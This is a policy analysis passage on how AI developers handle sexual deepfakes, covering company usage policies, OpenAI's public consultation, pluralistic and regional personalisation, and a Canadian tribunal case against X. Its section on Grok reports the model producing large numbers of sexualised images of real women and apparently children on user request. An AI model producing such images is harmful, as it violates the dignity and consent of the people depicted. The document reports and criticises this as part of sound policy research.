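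Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 lists a few hard constraints that its model Claude should never weigh against anything else, so they work like the rights-based rule. One covers sexual material involving children, but none covers sexual deepfakes of adults. For those, Claude is supposed to weigh considerations such as the probability, severity and reversibility of harm, and whether anyone has consented. The constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choosing the best policy for all of them. This resembles Öhman's argument for judging deepfakes as a practice, and it gives Claude a strong reason to refuse MAKING.

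Anthropic's usage policy is stricter because it forbids sexually explicit content in general. It would rule out FICTION, which has no victim, as well as MAKING. The company may have good reasons for ruling out FICTION, such as the kind of product it wants to sell, but protecting depicted people isn't one of them.

The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI bans content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery, listing it alongside child abuse and terrorism. It also bans pornography. But Google reserves the right to make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. Dworkin's view of rights similarly allows exceptions, but not for ordinary public benefits.

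xAI's acceptable use policy, in force from January 2025, left the least room for judgement on sexual deepfakes. It prohibited "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner", with no exception for art or satire.

| Developer | Sexual images of real adults | How fixed the limit is | Sexual fiction about invented adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2025 rules) | Prohibited without consent | Fixed for users; the model's own rules allow for context | Restricted, with exceptions for context |
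| Anthropic (2025 policy, 2026 constitution) | Prohibited as explicit content | Fixed for users; the model weighs harms | Prohibited if explicit |
| Google (2024 policy) | Prohibited without consent | Google may make exceptions | Prohibited if made for sexual gratification |
| xAI (2025 policy) | Prohibited if pornographic | Fixed for users | Not covered by the rule on likenesses |

None of these documents allows or prohibits a sexual deepfake based on what most raters prefer or how strongly they prefer it. Ratings may still affect how a model applies the rules, for instance whether it classifies a swimsuit picture as sexual.

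FINDING is the least settled request here too. Google's word "facilitates" seems broad enough to cover help with a search, whereas xAI's rule covers only depicting someone. Victims and detectives can have good reasons to search, so a policy that leaves room for judgement has some advantage.

### OpenAI's public consultation

OpenAI has also asked the public about its rules. For *Collective Alignment*, published in August 2025, it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world. Participants ranked several answers to prompts on which people's values differ, and explained their choices. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers by how well they followed the Model Spec, and compared the model's rankings with the participants'.

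The rankings mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI looked for changes to the Model Spec that would bring it closer to participants' views. Staff reviewed the proposals. They adopted some, mostly as clarifications, and declined or postponed others.

In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about what people think, and OpenAI kept the authority to decide. That is reasonable for a first attempt, and reporting which suggestions it declined makes it harder for the company to present its own decisions as the public's. But looking for places where the public disagrees with the rules may miss disagreements within the public. If women and men ranked two answers in opposite orders, the average could still match the Model Spec.

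The exercise was also about the Model Spec as a whole, so it doesn't show how people judge sexual deepfakes. A thousand people are enough to compare men and women on a question that everyone answers, but far too few to compare many countries on the same request or to learn much about people who have been depicted in a deepfake.

### Grok

In late 2025 it became obvious that a written limit may not be enforced. At the end of December, users began asking Grok, which is built into the social network X, to alter photographs of real people. According to Ding and colleagues, users generated thousands of sexualised images of women and girls. Many of these appeared publicly, in replies to the original photographs.

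The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. From a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok posted over 11 days, it estimated that Grok had posted about three million sexualised images in that period, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes 23,000 as the minimum number of child sexual abuse images. However, the figure is a projection from a sample, and the group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear, so not every image would meet a legal definition of abuse material. The group also did not check whether the adults shown had consented. Even if most of the three million images were innocuous, the rest would still mean many victims.

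xAI's rule against pornographic likenesses was in force throughout. Pictures of people in bikinis may not have broken it, but others did go further. The company's first response gave users little reason to think that it took the matter seriously. Techdirt recounts that Musk had Grok put his own head on a picture of a man in a bikini and replied "perfect". As criticism grew, X announced that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it.

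Under that response, the claim would be enforced against users after the image had been made. In January, X restricted image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing and would block such images in countries where they were illegal. By July 2026, xAI was suing one of its users over abuse images and was being sued by people who held the company itself responsible.

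Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January. Ofcom opened an investigation into X, which could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Paul Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus* reports that the European Commission and the British and Irish data protection authorities also started formal investigations. These investigations have moved much more slowly than the images spread. Ofcom was still publishing updates in October 2026, and Vergnolle describes the Commission's case as unresolved in December.

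Vergnolle argues that existing EU law should have prevented the episode. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X has published three of these risk assessments. None covered Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025.

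She concludes that xAI removed its safeguards or never built them because it wanted speed, edginess and market value. Her article is an opinion piece, and the motive is hard to prove. But X announced substantial restrictions within about two weeks of the outcry, which suggests it could have introduced them earlier.

A different aggregation rule wouldn't have helped, because all three kinds lead to refusing MAKING. The people depicted were exposed because a company released a system that did not carry out that refusal, even though the company's own policy required it and the public and most legislators supported it. A developer in that position needs better safeguards more than better ways of combining ratings.

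The EU's new ban would cover only some of the images Grok generated, because its definition excludes images of people in bikinis whose intimate parts are covered. Such images made up much of the early trend. A developer that banned only what the legal definition covers could allow them, even if the women in them judged the harm to be severe.

Other companies have also failed to enforce their rules consistently. Ding and colleagues cite reporting by *Wired* that people had used ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photographs of women to show them in bikinis. Meta prohibits advertisements for undressing apps, but a November letter published by Senator Wyden's office (2026) cites research linking a network of 444 apps to more than 84,000 advertisements on Meta's platforms since the start of that year.

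On the day the EU ban on sexualised deepfake apps took effect, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the apps from spreading (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*). A day later, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU.

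## Letting behaviour differ by user or country

Most of the methods so far look for one answer that a model will give everyone. A developer could instead let the model treat people differently, so that no group has to live with another's preferences. Researchers call this pluralistic alignment. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, set out three forms of it:

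- Overton pluralism: the model presents all the reasonable views in one answer. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society considers acceptable.
- Steerable pluralism: the model adopts a particular perspective, such as that of the user, a group or a country.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would.

Distributional pluralism is useful for simulating surveys, but on FINDING it would make a model comply at random 55% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this randomness is undesirable when a developer needs tight control over a model.

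Overton pluralism suits questions of opinion, such as whether making a private deepfake should be a crime. An early system, Modular Pluralism, consulted several models specialised for different communities and used another model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to cover the range of views. But MAKING is a request for an image, and an answer that includes the image complies with the request, even if it also presents many objections. Sorensen and colleagues also warn of false balance, which a model would create if it gave equal space to both sides of a 90–10 split.

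Steerable pluralism comes closest to avoiding aggregation, because each user or group can get the behaviour it prefers.

### Adapting to users, groups and places

A developer can train a separate reward model on each group's ratings and use the one that matches the user's group. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that adapt to a group or an individual from very little information.

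In *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025) adapted an image generator's safety limits to each user. They invented 1,000 users with attributes such as age, gender, religion and mental health, and used an AI model to guess which kinds of content each would want to ban or allow. They generated pairs of images, one safe and one unsafe, and marked the safe image as preferred if the user's list banned the content and the unsafe one if the list allowed it. A small add-on gives the generator a numerical summary of the user's profile. Before the training, the larger of their two generators had a 58% probability of producing an inappropriate image on test prompts. Afterwards, the probability was 39% under the most permissive of five profiles and 10% under the strictest.

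Regional settings change a model's behaviour according to the user's location. In January 2026, for example, X announced a block on certain Grok images that applied only where those images were illegal. The German broadcaster DW quotes the company as saying that the block covered images of real people in "bikinis, underwear, and similar attire". Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reports that the morning after the announcement, the Associated Press could still generate images of people in bikinis from a free account in California.

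### Assigning users to groups

A system can ask users about their preferences, infer them from behaviour, or guess them from traits such as sex and country. Guessing from traits is the least reliable. Ali and colleagues found that agreement about toxicity among raters of the same sex was only 0.38 for each sex, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On FINDING, a system that knew every user's sex and followed that sex's majority would match the preferences of 65% of users (30 women and 35 men in every 100). Giving everyone the same compliant answer would match 55%.

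The experiment by Lei and colleagues also supports asking users about their limits. With the smaller generator, a model given only a user's profile produced images within that user's limits 38% of the time, compared with 51% for a model given only the lists of banned and allowed content and 64% for one given both. Profiles would probably predict real people's limits even less well, because the AI model had derived the invented users' limits from these same profiles. Lei and colleagues recommend letting users choose their own settings, partly to avoid stereotyping.

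Varying behaviour by country is no simpler. None of the eight datasets that Saakyan and colleagues analysed recorded which culture raters felt they belonged to, so they preferred country of birth or longest residence to current residence, since a recent immigrant may not share local norms. A regional setting based on a user's current location would apply those norms to the immigrant anyway. Cultural zones are also broad, and the one labelled "Latin America" includes both Guatemala and the Philippines.

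Errors like these can be hard to notice. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses these figures is badly wrong about both groups, but it still chooses A half the time overall, as people do. A developer therefore has to check each group separately.

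Detailed profiles would reduce errors but create other risks. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) says they should be used only with informed, revocable consent, and warns that someone could use a person's profile to tailor persuasive messages to them. It also found that models adapted more readily to values such as concern for others than to self-enhancement, so personalisation may work better for some users than for others.

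How much an error matters depends on who suffers from it. A user who is wrongly refused FICTION knows about it and can change the setting, but when a system wrongly complies with MAKING, the user has no reason to complain and the depicted person may never find out.

### When the user is not the person harmed

Personalisation works best in cases like FICTION. The model can refuse users from the country whose raters object and write the scene for everyone else. A majority vote would override 30 raters and an intensity-weighted rule would override 70, but with personalisation all 100 get the response they prefer for themselves. Some objectors may still dislike that other people can read such scenes, but this gives them a weak claim to decide what strangers read, because the scenes mainly affect the users who asked for them.

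In the other three requests, the person most affected is someone else. Tailoring the answer to whoever asks lets the people who mind least about the harm decide on behalf of the person who suffers it. The people who ask are also unlikely to be typical. Suppose the model follows each user's own preference, and people who favour compliance are 20 times as likely to make the request as people who oppose it:

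| Request | People who favour compliance | Share of requests the model grants | Person most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAKING | 10% | 69% | The person depicted |
| FINDING | 55% | 96% | The celebrity |
| FICTION | 70% | 98% | The user |
| PARODY | 80% | 99% | The politician |

Under personalisation, the model grants most requests for MAKING, even though nine people in ten want it to refuse. Under either majority rule or the intensity-weighted rule, it would have refused them all. For this request, personalisation protects the depicted person less well than either form of aggregation.

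Separate reward models for women and men would avoid this result, because both sexes favour refusing MAKING. But on FINDING, the women's model would refuse and the men's would comply. A man looking for deepfakes of a female celebrity would get help, while the celebrity would not if she wanted to find the images and have them removed. On PARODY, a model that adapted to users' politics would produce the image for the politician's opponents, who are most likely to want to humiliate the politician with it.

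Lei and colleagues include sexuality and harassment among the subjects on which safety limits depend on the user. This makes sense for a user who doesn't want to see such images. But harassment has a target, and a user who is comfortable with it cannot consent on behalf of the person in the picture, who has no influence on the user's profile.

Defenders of personalisation can reply that they never meant it to be unlimited. Sorensen and colleagues want users to customise models only within guardrails, and *Personalisation within bounds* (2023) had proposed a policy framework with three tiers of restrictions. Lei and colleagues call for a universal safety floor that no profile can override, which would exclude, for example, child sexual abuse material.

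A floor is a good answer if it protects people from being depicted in sexual images without their consent. But the floor applies to everyone, so the developer still has to choose its contents for people who disagree about what it should include. Personalisation avoids the need for aggregation only on requests that don't seriously affect anyone but the user, and the developer first has to decide which requests those are.

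### A request that crosses borders

Regional settings raise the same problem when the people involved live in different countries. Suppose a man in an American state asks for a sexual deepfake of a former colleague in London, which he plans to send to friends in Seoul. His state has no law against making sexual deepfakes, but making this one without her consent would be a crime in England, and viewing it would be a crime in South Korea.

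| Whose country sets the limit | What the model does | What the developer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| The user's | May comply | Where the request comes from |
| The depicted person's | Refuses | Who she is and where she lives |
| The audience's | Refuses | Where the user will send the image |
| The strictest of the three | Refuses | All of these |

A developer usually knows only the user's approximate location, so a regional setting would probably depend on that. If the colleague's neighbour in London made the same request, the model would refuse. The colleague's protection would therefore depend on where the user was, and anyone in a permissive country could have the image made and then send it to people in London.

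In March 2025, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered X to delete an intimate image of a woman in the province that someone had posted without her consent. CP24's *Elon Musk's X platform handed $100K penalty* (2025) describes her as transgender and says the image had her head on a masculine body. X could not block the image in a single province, so it blocked it throughout Canada but left it visible in other countries.

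X argued that British Columbia's law stopped at the province's borders. In *Re X Corp* (2025), the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this defence and imposed the maximum penalty of $100,000. It said a national block was "really not a solution at all" for the woman in the image, because part of the harm is knowing that people might see it, and most of the world still could.

In November 2026, after X submitted more evidence, the tribunal accepted that blocking the image in Canada was a reasonable effort to comply. Steacy (2026), in *X can’t be ordered to delete intimate image from platform*, reports that the tribunal refused to impose a second penalty. An expert for X had said the image would be legal in the United States, and the tribunal relied on comity, the principle that countries should respect one another's sovereignty. The Canadian Press (2026), in *B.C. tribunal rules X can’t be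 fined for not deleting intimate image*, says the tribunal reversed the first penalty, but Steacy reports that X had asked a court to review that penalty and no decision had appeared.

Comity is a reason for governments to be careful about applying their laws abroad. It gives companies much less reason to follow the most permissive law. X already deletes posts that break its own terms of service, regardless of the law where the reader lives. An AI developer can likewise refuse MAKING everywhere, including where the image would be legal.

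### Following the depicted person's norms

If the user's norms are the wrong ones to follow, the obvious alternative is to follow those of the person depicted, and the Canadian case shows why this is appealing. Some people might see a picture of a woman's head on a masculine body as a crude joke, but a transgender woman could reasonably experience it as an attack on who she is. The national average would be a poor measure of how severely it harmed her.

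A model rarely knows what the depicted person would think. It may have only a name or a photograph, and a system that identified strangers and kept records of their beliefs would invade their privacy. Guessing from nationality or religion is no better. A model that refused to show a woman without a headscarf because she had a Muslim name would misjudge many women who never wear one. A model could also fail to protect a woman by assuming that she wouldn't mind because she came from a supposedly permissive country. Wu and Bodhwani argue that using demographic traits is most defensible for defining a population and checking how well a model serves it, not for assuming what any member thinks.

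A developer can do better by using evidence in the request itself. If a user supplies a photograph of a woman in a hijab, the model can refuse to remove the hijab without guessing her nationality. More generally, it could refuse to show real people more exposed than they are in the photograph, unless it has good evidence that they agreed. This would stop some people from trying swimwear on a picture of themselves, but that seems a small loss compared with the harm to someone who never agreed.

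That rule wouldn't stop a fabricated video of a fully clothed woman kissing a man. A developer could also let people register an objection to any romantic or sexual depiction of themselves, so that it wouldn't have to guess their standard. But this puts the burden on the people depicted. In the Canadian case, accounts were still posting the image about a year and a half after the tribunal's first order, and X was still blocking copies as the woman reported them. Most people also wouldn't register an objection before somebody had targeted them.

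### The case for regional variation

A single global rule doesn't avoid these disagreements, because it has to use somebody's standard of what is sexual or intimate. A developer who applied the EU's narrow definition everywhere would impose it on communities that want much stronger protection for images without nudity.

The strictest standard would not work everywhere either. In some places, a picture of a woman beside a man can put her in danger, but a model that refused to show any real woman beside a man would be useless for ordinary news, family and wedding photographs.

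Regional settings are useful even though some abuse crosses borders. Former partners, classmates and colleagues often live in the same country as the person they target, and so do many of the people whose reactions matter to the victim. The user's location is then a reasonable guide to how much damage an image could do, though a poor guide to what a particular victim believes. A stricter setting in Bangladesh could prevent some abuse there without restricting users in Denmark.

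*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) proposes layers that would allow this: a universal floor, then local norms, then each user's preferences within those limits. For sexual deepfakes, the local layer should only be able to add protection for the people depicted. A country could extend the rule against MAKING to kissing or the removal of a headscarf, but a permissive country could not opt out of it. FICTION could follow a local default that adult users can change.

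Even extra protection can do harm if the developer bases it on the views of the national majority. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can reproduce a country's dominant norm without reflecting substantial disagreement there. A rule against showing women without headscarves, for example, could stop a woman from editing a picture of herself. The people most likely to appear in such images should have a large say in what the local rule covers, and the rule should let them consent to images of themselves that their neighbours would disapprove of.
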